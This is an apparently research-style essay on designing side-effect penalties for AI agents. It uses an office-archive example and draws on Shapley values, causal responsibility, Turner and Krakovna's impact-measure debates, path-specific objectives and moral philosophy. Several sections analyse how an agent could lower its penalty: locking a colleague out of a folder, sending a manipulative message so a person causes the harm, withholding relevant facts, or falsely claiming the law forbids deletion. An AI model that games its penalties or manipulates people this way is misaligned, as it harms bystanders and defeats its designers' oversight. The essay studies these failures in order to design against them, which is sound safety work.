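Derek Parfit argued against shares because they can credit people for results that would have happened without them. In an example that Philosophy Now reprints, a rescuer can help to lift a hundred trapped miners or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If she leaves, somebody else will take her place and the miners will still be saved. By the magazine's calculation, a fifth of the credit for the miners is worth 20 lives, so shares favour staying, although leaving saves ten more people. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*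 (Parfit, 1984) concludes that people should judge an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives.

Rohin Shah gave the best example on the other side. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If both back the joint project, each has a counterfactual effect of 15, which would fall to 10 if they switched to a separate project, so they stay and produce 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each gets credit for 7.5 units from the joint project or 10 from a separate one, so both switch. The post's author replied that Alice should count persuading Bob to switch as one of her options, which would gain 5 units. Shah agreed in theory, but thought people rarely do this in practice. He recommended that people consider such scenarios, but did not insist on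 Shapley values.

The full difference works better for a penalty that guides one agent. Suppose that posting the correction reduces the agent's task reward by 3 units but saves the office 5. The agent should post it, and will do so if its penalty for the uncorrected notice is 5, but not if the penalty is 2.5.

Shares are useful when several agents with separate penalties decide whether to take on a job together. A job with a reward of 8 and an expected loss of 6 is worth doing. But if the agent and an AI colleague would each receive 4, both would refuse the job if their penalties were 5 and 6. Both would accept if they were penalized only for their shares of the loss, 2.5 and 3.5. Shares also suit an office that has to divide a repair bill, since the total payments should not exceed the bill.

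### When either of two notices would have been enough

Suppose that two agents post the same misleading notice, and that either notice alone raises the chance of deletion to 0.6, while both together raise it no further. If the designer removes one agent, the expected loss is still 6, so each agent's effect is 0. The notices together add 5 units of expected loss, but neither agent receives a penalty for them.

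Lawyers' but-for test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, has this weakness too. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man, each inflicting a wound that could have killed him. He would still have died if any one of them had not fired, so under the test none of the shots caused his death.

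In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use a structural model, a set of equations that show how each event depends on others. An act counts as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some permitted change to the other events. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one more vote would decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive, so its degree is 1. By the same rule, each marksman's degree is 1/3.

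With two notices, removing one makes the other decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. This applies only when the colleague would not have deleted the copy anyway, which means u is between 0.1 and 0.6 with shared draws. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. An agent that knew these odds and expected both notices to go up has a blame of 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. Multiplying by the loss of 10 gives 2.5 units for each agent, or 5 for both.

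These degrees do not generally add up to a fixed total. The colleague's own degree is 1 whenever she deletes the copy, which adds another 6 units and brings the sum to 11. Lagnado and colleagues count this as a strength, since courts do not shorten a murder sentence when several people took part. Their experiments also suggest that people will hold more than one person fully responsible for the same result.

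The degree of responsibility can depend on what the model includes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only the throws, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes which rock hit the bottle, Billy's is 0. Likewise, if the colleague read only one of the notices before deleting the archive, the other had no effect on her. To find this out, a designer would need a record of which notices she opened.

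The Shapley value also avoids a penalty of zero. The same calculation, now with six possible orders, gives each agent about 0.83 units and the colleague 4.33. The agents' combined penalty is about 1.67, less than the 2.5 that one agent would receive for a single notice, so duplicating a harmful message lowers the total penalty for the agents. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains why the colleague's share is so large. The Shapley value counts every group to which a participant belongs, and neither notice causes harm without her. A measure based only on the smallest group does not take this into account.

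If the designer instead treats the colleague as part of the world and divides only the extra 5 units, each agent is assigned 2.5. *Shapley values* applies the same kind of division to ten people who each release a copy of the same harmful AI model. The first release does all the damage, 10 million units, but the other nine people would have caused the same damage without it. Each person's counterfactual effect is therefore zero, but each person's share is 1 million units.

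Another option is to keep a single tally for both agents, measured against a baseline in which both do nothing from now on. The agent that posts first then has 5 counted against it, and the other has 0. The total is correct, but each agent has a reason to wait for the other to post.

### Tests for each error

The tests below use the archive's numbers. "Surprise" means whatever remains of the change in expected loss after the designer subtracts the charges.

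| Error | Symptom | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping signs | The notice and correction cost 5 or 10 in total | Post both, and check whether the charges cancel |
| Short rollout | Surprises average 5 after the notice | Lengthen the rollout past the colleague's decision |
| Wrong model of how people react to the notice | Surprises do not average zero after the notice | Compare predicted and actual losses with the notice |
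| Wrong model of what people do unprompted | Surprises do not average zero when the agent is idle | Compare predicted and actual losses without the notice |
| Charging again at every step | The total is 35 and grows with the length of the task | Add idle steps at the end |
| Charging for the notice and for not correcting it | The agent pays 10 for an increase of 5 | Change both steps together and compare the saving |
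| Holding other people's decisions fixed | The notice costs nothing | Remove the notice and let the colleague decide again |
| Adding effects across people | The effects total 11 for a loss of 6 | Remove everybody together and compare the saving |
| Several sufficient causes | Each notice costs nothing, but the loss rises by 5 | Remove all the notices together |

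## Charging for people's reactions or exempting them

Charging the agent 5 units for the misleading notice attributes the colleague's deletion to the agent. A designer could instead exempt the deletion because the colleague decided on it herself. Charging for people's reactions gives the agent an incentive to limit them, which is called clinginess. Exempting those reactions gives it an incentive for scapegoating, which means getting other people to cause an effect so that the agent isn't charged for it.

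### Locking the folder

Suppose the agent can lock the colleague out of the folder that holds the old copy. If it posts the notice and locks the folder, nobody deletes anything and the expected loss is 0, compared with 1 if the agent had never acted. With the initial inaction baseline and a single charge at the end, the charge is 0 under a loss-only measure and 1 under an any-change measure, which counts the improvement. The charge for posting the notice alone is 5, so the agent can reduce its charge by 4 or 5 units if it also takes the decision away from the colleague.

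A correction would also bring the charge to 0, but only if she reads it. If the correction left the chance of deletion at 0.2, the charge would be 1 unit for the notice and correction and, under a loss-only measure, 0 for the notice and lock.

In a 2018 discussion, Krakovna and Turner distinguished between an agent restraining people after it acts and restraining them before. Krakovna argued that the stepwise baseline removes any reason to restrain people afterwards, since their reaction is by then part of the baseline. Before the action, however, the rollout includes their likely reaction, so the agent will prefer actions that lead people to change less. Krakovna called this "ex ante" clinginess and thought it desirable on the whole, since it also discourages the agent from channelling its effects through long chains of events.

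Turner agreed that the property would be good if a reasonable person acted on it. But an agent could also gain by restricting people's reactions in advance as tightly as possible, and he thought ruling this out would require a separate check on the agent's intentions.

The archive's numbers support both of them. The last row assumes that the notice can wait until the folder is locked.

| What the agent does | Initial inaction, losses only | Initial inaction, any change | Stepwise with long rollout, losses only | Stepwise with long rollout, any change |
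|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the notice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Posts the notice, then locks the folder | 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Locks the folder, then posts the notice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the stepwise baseline, locking the folder afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, and an any-change measure adds 6 units for it. Locking it first reduces the penalty as much as it does under the initial inaction baseline. Krakovna's preference for actions that provoke fewer changes makes sense when the agent is choosing between a clear notice and a vague one, but locking the folder is rewarded in the rollout in the same way, because it also leads to fewer deletions.

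### Counting the options the colleague loses

In another exchange that year, Krakovna doubted that penalizing an agent for people's reactions would lead it to stop people from acting, because doing so is itself a large effect. Turner replied that he did not know how to count it as one without giving the agent a strong reason to offset. In the archive example, Krakovna's argument works only if the designer measures what the colleague can no longer do, because the lock barely changes the office's losses.

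Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use such a measure to study bystanders, people who share a space with an AI assistant that works for somebody else. It is based on empowerment, an estimate of how much control a person has over what happens next:

E(s) = I(A; S_H | S₀ = s)

A is what the person does over the next H steps from state s, and S_H is the state at the end. I is the mutual information between A and S_H, the number of bits an observer learns about the outcome by learning what she did. It is 0 if the outcome is the same whatever she does.

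If the colleague's decision alone determines whether the old copy survives, E depends only on how evenly balanced that decision is. She deletes the copy with probability 0.1 without the notice and 0.6 with it, so E is 0.47 bits without the notice and 0.97 bits with it. If the folder is locked, E is 0. A penalty on lost empowerment would apply to locking the folder but not to the misleading notice, which by this measure roughly doubles her control. An older definition takes the maximum over all the probabilities with which she might delete the copy, and gives 1 bit with or without the notice. Neither definition accounts for the fact that she has been misinformed.

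A designer could combine the two penalties, one for the office's losses and one of w units for each bit of control the colleague loses. Under the older definition, the lock adds a penalty of w, so a loss-only agent stops locking the folder once w exceeds 5. But if the archive were worth 1,000 units instead of 10, the notice alone would carry a penalty of 500, and the agent would lock the folder unless w exceeded 500. So for any fixed w, the agent would still lock a sufficiently valuable folder.

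Yang and colleagues tested how often an assistant reduces a bystander's empowerment in small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and movable boxes. They generated 100 layouts for each level of ability and trained the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
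|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The ability to freeze people mattered only when the assistant had the wrong objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so its estimate already accounted for those movements.

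In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as a loss because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random and would sometimes have moved the box. With an inaction baseline, leaving someone trapped would not count as a loss.

They also tried an objective that gives equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Counting lost options therefore helps with clinginess, but somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's options against another's.

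### Turner's construction for exempting reactions

In 2018 Turner worked out a rule that penalizes an agent for its own effects but not for other people's. His setting has two players, a human H and a machine M, and effects(π_H, π_M) stands for all the immediate and delayed side effects that occur if they follow the plans π_H and π_M. He assumed that the machine predicts everything perfectly and can identify every other agent, and that side effects are separate events, such as a vase breaking. He built up the rule in three stages.

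**One choice.** The machine acts once and then does nothing. It pays for

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, noop)

where the minus sign removes every effect that would have happened anyway. This is the usual comparison with inaction.

**Repeated choices.** Now both players act many times, but nothing they do changes which actions are available later or what those actions do. The human can watch the machine and respond. Turner wanted to respect the human's right to change their mind, so he simulated a human who behaves as if the machine had carried out its plan, in a world where the machine in fact does nothing:

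effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H | π_M, noop)

Here π_H | π_M is what the human does after seeing the machine follow π_M. In the archive example, the colleague in the baseline behaves as if she had read the notice. She deletes the old copy with probability 0.6 in both worlds, so the agent receives no penalty. Holding her decision fixed is a mistake if the designer wants to count the notice's whole effect, but Turner did it deliberately to leave her decision out.

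Suppose the machine pushes a vase to where the human can reach it, and the human decides to break it. The previous rule compares this with a world in which the human tries to break the vase but it is out of reach. The vase survives in that world, so the rule still penalizes the machine for the human's decision.

Turner's solution was to make a separate comparison for each step of the plan, between carrying out the plan through that step and stopping just before it. By the time the human breaks the vase, both versions include the push, so the vase breaks in both and the machine is penalized only for moving the vase.

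An early version of this rule also penalized the machine for harm that the rest of its plan prevents, such as the breaking of a vase that it pushes off a table and then catches. Turner therefore counted an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time step, when the machine carries out the whole plan. Unlike the ordinary stepwise baseline, this gives the machine a reason to catch the vase.

The table applies the three rules to the archive. In the last column, the folder starts locked, and the agent unlocks it when posting the notice.

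| Rule | Colleague could always delete the copy | Agent unlocked the folder |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 5 | 6 |
| Repeated choices | 0 | 6 |
| General case | 0 | 0 |

Krakovna liked the general rule but raised two problems. The first was that the agent might avoid penalties for its own delayed effects, as it does under a stepwise baseline without a rollout. Turner answered that both simulations continue past the current step, so the rule penalizes the agent exactly once for anything it causes directly. Krakovna also suggested simulating the whole environment instead of the human, since things other than people react to an agent too. But a rule that exempts every process that reacts also exempts a conveyor belt that carries a vase to its destruction, so Turner's rule depends on treating people differently from conveyor belts.

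### What the exemption rewards

Turner thought his rule solved clinginess but became useless if the machine could manipulate the human, because the machine could use threats or more direct coercion to make the human do harmful things for it. Suppose the notice is optional, and the agent earns 3 units if somebody frees the storage space used by the old copy. The agent could post the notice, delete the copy itself, or write a more alarming message that ensures the colleague deletes it.

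| What the agent does | Expected reward | Net, if reactions count | Net, if reactions are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Deletes the copy itself | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| Posts the notice | 1.8 | −3.2 | 1.8 |
| Sends the alarming message | 3 | −6 | 3 |

If people's reactions count against the agent, it does best by staying silent. If they are exempt, it does best by sending the most manipulative message available, even though the office then loses as much as it would if the agent had deleted the copy itself.

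Turner concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the agent is held responsible for everything, which gives it a reason to keep other people's choices fixed. At the other, it is held responsible only for its own acts, and the designer has to assume that nobody can corrupt the people around it. Turner could not see how to distinguish, without a value judgement, a machine that forces somebody at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action is followed by somebody deciding to break it. Moral philosophers and courts do make such judgements, partly by asking whether the choice was free and informed.

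He suspected that a better rule, if one exists, would either limit what the agent knows or resemble the Shapley value. The Shapley value weakens both bad incentives but doesn't remove them. If the colleague counts as a participant, it charges the agent 2.5 units for the notice. Under a loss-only measure, locking the folder would then save 2.5 units instead of 5. And if freeing the space were worth 6 units, the agent would still gain 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1 by posting the notice, compared with 0.6 by staying silent.

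Krakovna agreed that exempting people's reactions could be very bad, but she described the trade-off differently. In her view, Turner's rule avoids offsetting but permits manipulation, while comparing with a world where the agent never acted avoids manipulation but permits offsetting. She wondered whether some combination could avoid both problems. A stepwise baseline with a long rollout comes close, but the agent still has a motive to lock the folder first.

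### Removing the motive to work through people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's motive for influencing people instead of penalizing the influence. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it. For example, a person's political beliefs are delicate. The agent should not use them as a means to an end, but it need not keep them constant.

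In a causal diagram, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to its reward. A path-specific objective removes this incentive for a delicate variable by cutting the arrows into it. The designer chooses a default action, estimates the value the delicate variable would take after that action, and scores every action as if the variable had that value.

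In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 unit. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can knock the person into a river. An ordinary agent knocks the person in and earns 10. With the path-specific objective, the designer scores each action as if the person were still on the path. This makes the short path worthless, so the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent uses the short path. A penalty on any change in the person's position might give the agent a reason to stop the person from moving.

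For the agent that wants the storage space, the designer could treat the colleague's belief about the old copy as delicate. Every message would then have the same expected reward as silence (0.3 units), so the agent would have no reason to frighten her into deleting anything.

This does not help if the task itself requires the notice. The agent posts it without intending to mislead anyone, the office still has an extra expected loss of 5 units, and the agent has no reason to post a correction. The designer could add an ordinary charge for the loss, but any charge for what the colleague does makes the agent's score depend on her beliefs again, which gives the agent a reason to influence them. The agent would gain by telling her that the law forbids deleting the old copy, whether or not that is true.

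In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. A designer can remove an incentive by restricting what the system can affect, or perhaps by penalizing influence heavily. Ignoring a causal path only hides the incentive, since the system can still affect people through that path.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They tested it on simulated recommendation systems with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system chose articles at random.

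The method also needs a simulator or strong assumptions, because no experiment can measure these path-specific effects over more than one time step.

*Counterfactual control incentives*, by Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, describes another way it can fail. A game company's AI chooses opponents for new players and earns money when those players buy weapons. A mace and a longsword are equally good, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to somebody with a mace comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. The designer tells the AI to predict purchases as if the player's opinion had not changed. But the AI has never seen a player who gained the skill without changing their opinion, so it may attribute the purchases to the skill and keep matching new players against opponents with maces.

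Researchers who had worked on the approach accepted that an agent could influence a variable without an incentive to control it, and they renamed the concept to make this clearer. Gorman and Armstrong thought the danger was greater than this implied, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating people deliberately.

Another commenter gave an example in which the method does some good. A site suggests up to five posts in turn, stopping if the user doesn't follow a link. The user follows each link to a cat post with probability 0.5. The probability for a first panda post is 0.4, but a user who reads one will follow every later panda link. A series of five panda posts therefore brings an average of 2 clicks, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. An agent that ignores its influence on the user's taste expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

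### Limiting the agent's own power

Turner later decided that responsibility was the wrong thing to measure. Another commenter had argued that a robust impact measure would need many details to assign responsibility. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, for example, who is responsible depends on things like Carl's age. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement", and said that simple measures already worked in complex environments. He came to think the designer should instead limit how much power the agent gains, where power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

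Penalizing gains in power deals with the lock more directly than penalizing the colleague's reactions. Controlling who can open a folder lets the agent do more than before, so the agent is penalized for the lock itself, whatever the lock prevents. It would also be penalized for acquiring a reliable way to steer its colleagues. But the misleading notice gives the agent hardly any power, so the penalty would be almost zero even though the office would lose its archive. Limiting power is meant to prevent catastrophes, so a designer who also wants to prevent smaller harms, such as the loss of an archive, needs a second rule.

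Turner's claim about complex environments also has critics. *AI Agents Should be Regulated (2025)* argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because the measures require the designer to observe the state of the world. The overseers' scores that Overman and Bayati use partly avoid this problem because they don't require a full description of the state.

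### Measuring influence on people

A designer who wants to charge for influence itself could start by charging for manipulative wording. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well wording predicts influence, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person either discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the model or read a set of cards. The researchers gave the model the same kind of hidden goal in two versions of the discussion, but told it to use manipulative techniques in one and not to deceive anybody in the other.

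In the public-policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the researchers had asked for such cues, and 8.8% when they had not. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. A penalty on manipulative wording would therefore have been more than three times as large for the first version, although both had about the same influence. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a penalty calibrated in one country may be wrong in another.

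The cards favoured one side, as the model did. The experiment therefore measured what conversation adds to one-sided reading, and a comparison with silence might have given a different figure.

The alternative is to charge for the change in what somebody believes. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion (2026)* does the opposite and trains a model to persuade by rewarding such changes. After each turn, the researchers question a second language model to estimate its belief B, and the persuader receives

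(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

The persuader's reward depends on the change in belief, because rewarding the level of belief would reward the persuader for agreement that already existed. Over a conversation, the rewards add up to half the difference between the final and initial beliefs.

Reversing the sign would produce a penalty on influence, but its baseline would be what the person believed at the start. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a poor baseline because people change their minds without being manipulated, and many changes are good, such as learning something from the news. In the archive, the correction changes the colleague's belief just as the notice does. Carroll and colleagues describe comparing with "natural shifts" instead, the changes that would have happened without the system.

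*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems (2022)* predicts how a recommendation system will change its users' preferences, defines a set of "safe shifts" and penalizes departures from them. Systems trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than systems trained without it. The researchers could check this because they knew their simulated users' preferences, but they note that for real people there is no ground truth to check against.

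Real people are also hard to predict. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models predicted how far conversations with a possibly manipulative model would shift people's beliefs. Their predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people, and the models systematically misjudged the size of the shifts.

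Asking people directly what they prefer may change their answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. They also note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, often for good reasons. They want designers to govern and limit an AI system's influence, since a system that people use every day will inevitably influence them.

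Users may not welcome an agent that limits its influence on them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might be weakening people's own judgement, for example by writing personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. If a designer trains an agent on such ratings, a charge for influence has to outweigh the extra approval that influence brings.

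## Moral arguments about consequences of another person's free choice

Turner needed a value judgement to distinguish a machine that forces somebody to break a vase from one whose action somebody merely reacts to by breaking it. Moral philosophers have argued about that judgement for decades. Some hold that a second person's free choice relieves the first person of responsibility for what follows, while others hold that both can be responsible.

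To test their arguments on the archive, suppose the agent could post either the misleading notice used so far or an honest one. The honest notice lists the material missing from the new copy and adds that the old copy takes up storage the office pays for. The colleague decides that the space matters more and deletes the old copy with probability 0.6, just as she would after the misleading notice. Other staff needed the material, so the loss is still 10 units. Each notice therefore adds 5 units of expected loss, and the two cases differ only in what she knows when she decides.

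### Gewirth's principle of the intervening action

In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?*, Alan Gewirth (1981) imagines terrorists who threaten to destroy a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, whatever the consequences. Gewirth therefore has to explain why this refusal does not violate the rights of the thousands who may die.

He finds three familiar explanations inadequate. The first is that Abrams does not intend the deaths, but a manufacturer who puts carcinogens in food doesn't intend any either, and is still responsible for them. The second is that Abrams only lets people die, but so does somebody who won't throw a rope to a drowning man. The third is that Abrams refuses out of respect for his mother, but it is unclear how he then respects the residents he could have saved.

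Gewirth's answer is the principle of the intervening action. Suppose A's act leads to C being harmed. A is not morally responsible for the harm if another person, B, acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth's reason is that B's act, unlike A's, is the more direct cause and is sufficient for the harm as it occurs. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of teaching notes, explains more simply that nothing Abrams does is enough to blow up the city.

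Gewirth also applies the principle to Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations. Gewirth puts the responsibility on King's opponents, who chose to respond with violence.

In the archive example, the principle exempts the agent after the honest notice, provided the colleague at least knowingly risks the loss. It does not exempt the agent after the misleading notice, because the colleague doesn't know that the new copy is incomplete. These results are plausible, but Gewirth's reason does not explain them. In both cases, the colleague's deletion is the more direct cause of the loss and is sufficient for it, whatever she believes. The difference comes entirely from the condition about knowledge, which needs a separate justification.

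Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tested the principle with a case in which the terrorists would spare the city if Abrams broke a trivial promise, and he refuses. The principle still makes the terrorists responsible for every death and Abrams for none, a kind of result that Pomona College calls too strong. Gewirth accepts that people should break a fairly unimportant promise if somebody threatens to kill hostages otherwise. So even on his view, the fact that somebody else would do the killing does not settle what a person ought to do.

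The principle also gives an odd result if Abrams gives in. He then acts knowingly between the threat and his mother's death, so the principle makes him completely responsible for it. By the same reasoning, an agent that threatened a colleague into deleting an archive would be exempt, because the colleague would know what she was deleting. The principle also needs to require that B's choice be free.

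One consideration favours some version of it. Gewirth quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot's observation that if threats can change our duties, anybody who wants us to do wrong need only threaten to do something worse. A side-effect penalty has this weakness. Suppose somebody threatens to delete ten archives, a loss of 100 units, unless the agent deletes one, a loss of 10. The office loses 100 if the agent does nothing, so a penalty that counts only losses in the total relative to inaction is zero for deleting the one archive. If the designer leaves the threatened deletions out of the baseline, the penalty is 10, as it would be without the threat.

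### Williams on negative responsibility

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Bernard Williams objected to the doctrine of negative responsibility, which makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he thought the doctrine holds people responsible for too much, including what other people do.

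In Williams's best-known example, a traveller named Jim comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one of them. Williams thinks that shooting one may well be right, but he objects to treating the answer as obvious, as if it made no difference to Jim that the captain would be the one killing the captives, for his own purposes, if Jim refused.

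An inaction baseline already excludes negative responsibility. If each death counts as a loss of 1, Jim's penalty for refusing is 0 even though twenty people die, because refusing is what he does in the baseline. Likewise, an agent that says nothing about the archive gets no penalty for the 1 unit that the office loses on average to unprompted deletions.

But the penalty doesn't capture the rest of Williams's objection. If Jim shoots one captive, a loss-only measure also gives him no penalty, because that captive dies in the baseline too. An any-change measure penalizes him by 19 for the lives he saves. Neither measure accounts for the fact that Jim has killed somebody. *Preliminary objection to Williams*, an online study guide, takes Williams's real target to be the utilitarian's practice of looking at the situation from no particular person's point of view, which Jim cannot do.

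Williams's argument supports not penalizing the agent when it stays silent, but it does not help much with the two notices, because posting either one, honest or misleading, is an action by the agent.

### Scanlon on persuasion

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), T. M. Scanlon argued that a government cannot justify restricting speech by pointing to harmful acts that listeners commit merely because the speaker convinced them that those acts were worth doing. A listener who acts on a speaker's reasons has judged them for herself, and her judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution. Scanlon did not extend this protection to someone who publishes an easy recipe for nerve gas, because that person supplies a means and not just a reason.

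This fits the honest notice well. The agent gives the colleague the cost of storage as a reason to delete the old copy, and she weighs it against a list of what the office would lose. She also uses her own judgement after the misleading notice, but she relies on a false premise that the agent supplied.

Scanlon's principle still protects both notices, because it also stops governments from justifying restrictions on speech by the harm of people coming to hold false beliefs. He later found such results implausible, and in a 1979 essay he said the principle was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising. The principle also limits what governments may do to citizens, and a designer who trains an agent is not restricting a citizen's speech. But the colleague still has an interest in hearing and judging reasons, and a penalty can affect what the agent tells her.

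### The case for counting the consequences anyway

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, counts a foreseeable loss no matter who brings it about, so the loss from each notice is 5 units. Parfit's advice to judge an act by the difference it makes gives the same figure.

Anyone who holds a person less responsible for a consequence because somebody else's choice helped cause it has to explain why that choice matters. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish thought that people judge recklessness about a natural event differently from recklessness about what another person will do, but he found the source of this view "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward (2016) quotes him in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* and, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, describes the idea that an intervening agent reduces responsibility as still "an intuition in search of a foundation".

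Probability explains part of it. In one of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages property. The worker's mistake leads to damage only if a vandal comes along, so it is less risky than the vandal's driving. Similarly, in the archive, the notice adds 5 units of expected loss, while the deletion causes a loss of 10. But the 5 units already include the chance that the colleague decides not to delete anything, so a designer who reduced them further because the choice was the colleague's would be counting her freedom twice.

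Bazargan-Forward thinks probability is only part of the explanation. The vandal also wrongs the worker by turning his mistake into a contribution to a theft the worker never wanted. This makes the vandal's conduct worse without excusing the worker's, so it can explain why people judge the vandal more harshly. A colleague who trusted the misleading notice has a similar complaint against whoever misled her, since she took part in a loss she would have refused to cause.

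Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that an intervening agent need not reduce the first agent's responsibility at all. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends a similar view with two cases. In one, a man named Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots at him, with a 0.8 chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is a 0.8 chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

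In both cases Stringer acts freely, intends the death, and brings it about in roughly the way he foresaw. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both. Omar is also fully to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount that has to be split between them, unlike the total that Shapley values divide.

A cause can make an act more likely without making it unavoidable, so one person can cause another's free act. Some philosophers would object that nobody can do this. Blomberg replies that their view makes ordinary life hard to understand, since people who ask for directions cause others to give them.

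Stringer tells the truth and Omar knows what he is doing, so honesty alone cannot excuse an agent. The agent is in Stringer's position if it posts the honest notice in order to get the old copy deleted, but not if it posts the misleading notice by mistake. Blomberg does think, however, that people can be responsible to a lesser degree for wrongs they bring about through recklessness or negligence. On this view, the agent's purpose matters more than the colleague's freedom. A designer usually can't observe an agent's purpose, but can check whether the agent gains anything when the colleague deletes the copy.

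### Blame for the past and guidance for the future

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgement that somebody is responsible for what they did. A side-effect penalty is meant to change what the agent chooses, and it can work even if nobody could sensibly blame the agent. A designer therefore does not need to know whether software meets the conditions for responsibility. Blomberg's conditions, for example, include being able to feel and understand guilt and indignation, though he allows that some of his conditions may not be necessary.

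The charge used to guide an agent may not match the blame for its action. Suppose the backup program wrongly reported that the new copy was complete, and the agent believed it. The agent had a good excuse, but a charge of 5 still gives it a reason to check the copy next time. If instead an agent lies about the copy in a notice that nobody reads, the chance of deletion stays at 0.1, so the charge is 0, even though a person who did this would deserve blame.

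Since a penalty is meant to guide behavior, arguments about what somebody deserves do not settle how large it should be. Even if Gewirth is right that King was not to blame for the riots, King would still have had reason to consider where violence was likely when he planned a march. But the aim of guiding behavior also gives reasons to treat informed choices differently.

Penalizing the agent for its colleague's informed choices gives it a motive to withhold facts from her. Suppose the agent could list the missing material but leave out the cost of storage, and the colleague would then delete the old copy with probability 0.2. Hiding this fact, which bears on her decision, would reduce the agent's penalty from 5 units to 1. Exempting her informed choices removes this motive, but it also lets an agent that wants the copy gone select the facts most likely to persuade her, as Stringer did, which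 is a form of scapegoating.

The other reason is that an informed decision is evidence about the size of the loss, which the example fixes at 10 units but designers rarely know. If someone with the authority to decide reads the list and still prefers the storage space, the missing material may be worth less than the designer assumed. If the designer then lowers the loss to 2 units, the charge for the honest notice falls to 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit, even if the other person's choice didn't break the chain of causes. The charge for the misleading notice stays at 5 units, because a decision made without knowing what would be lost provides no such evidence.

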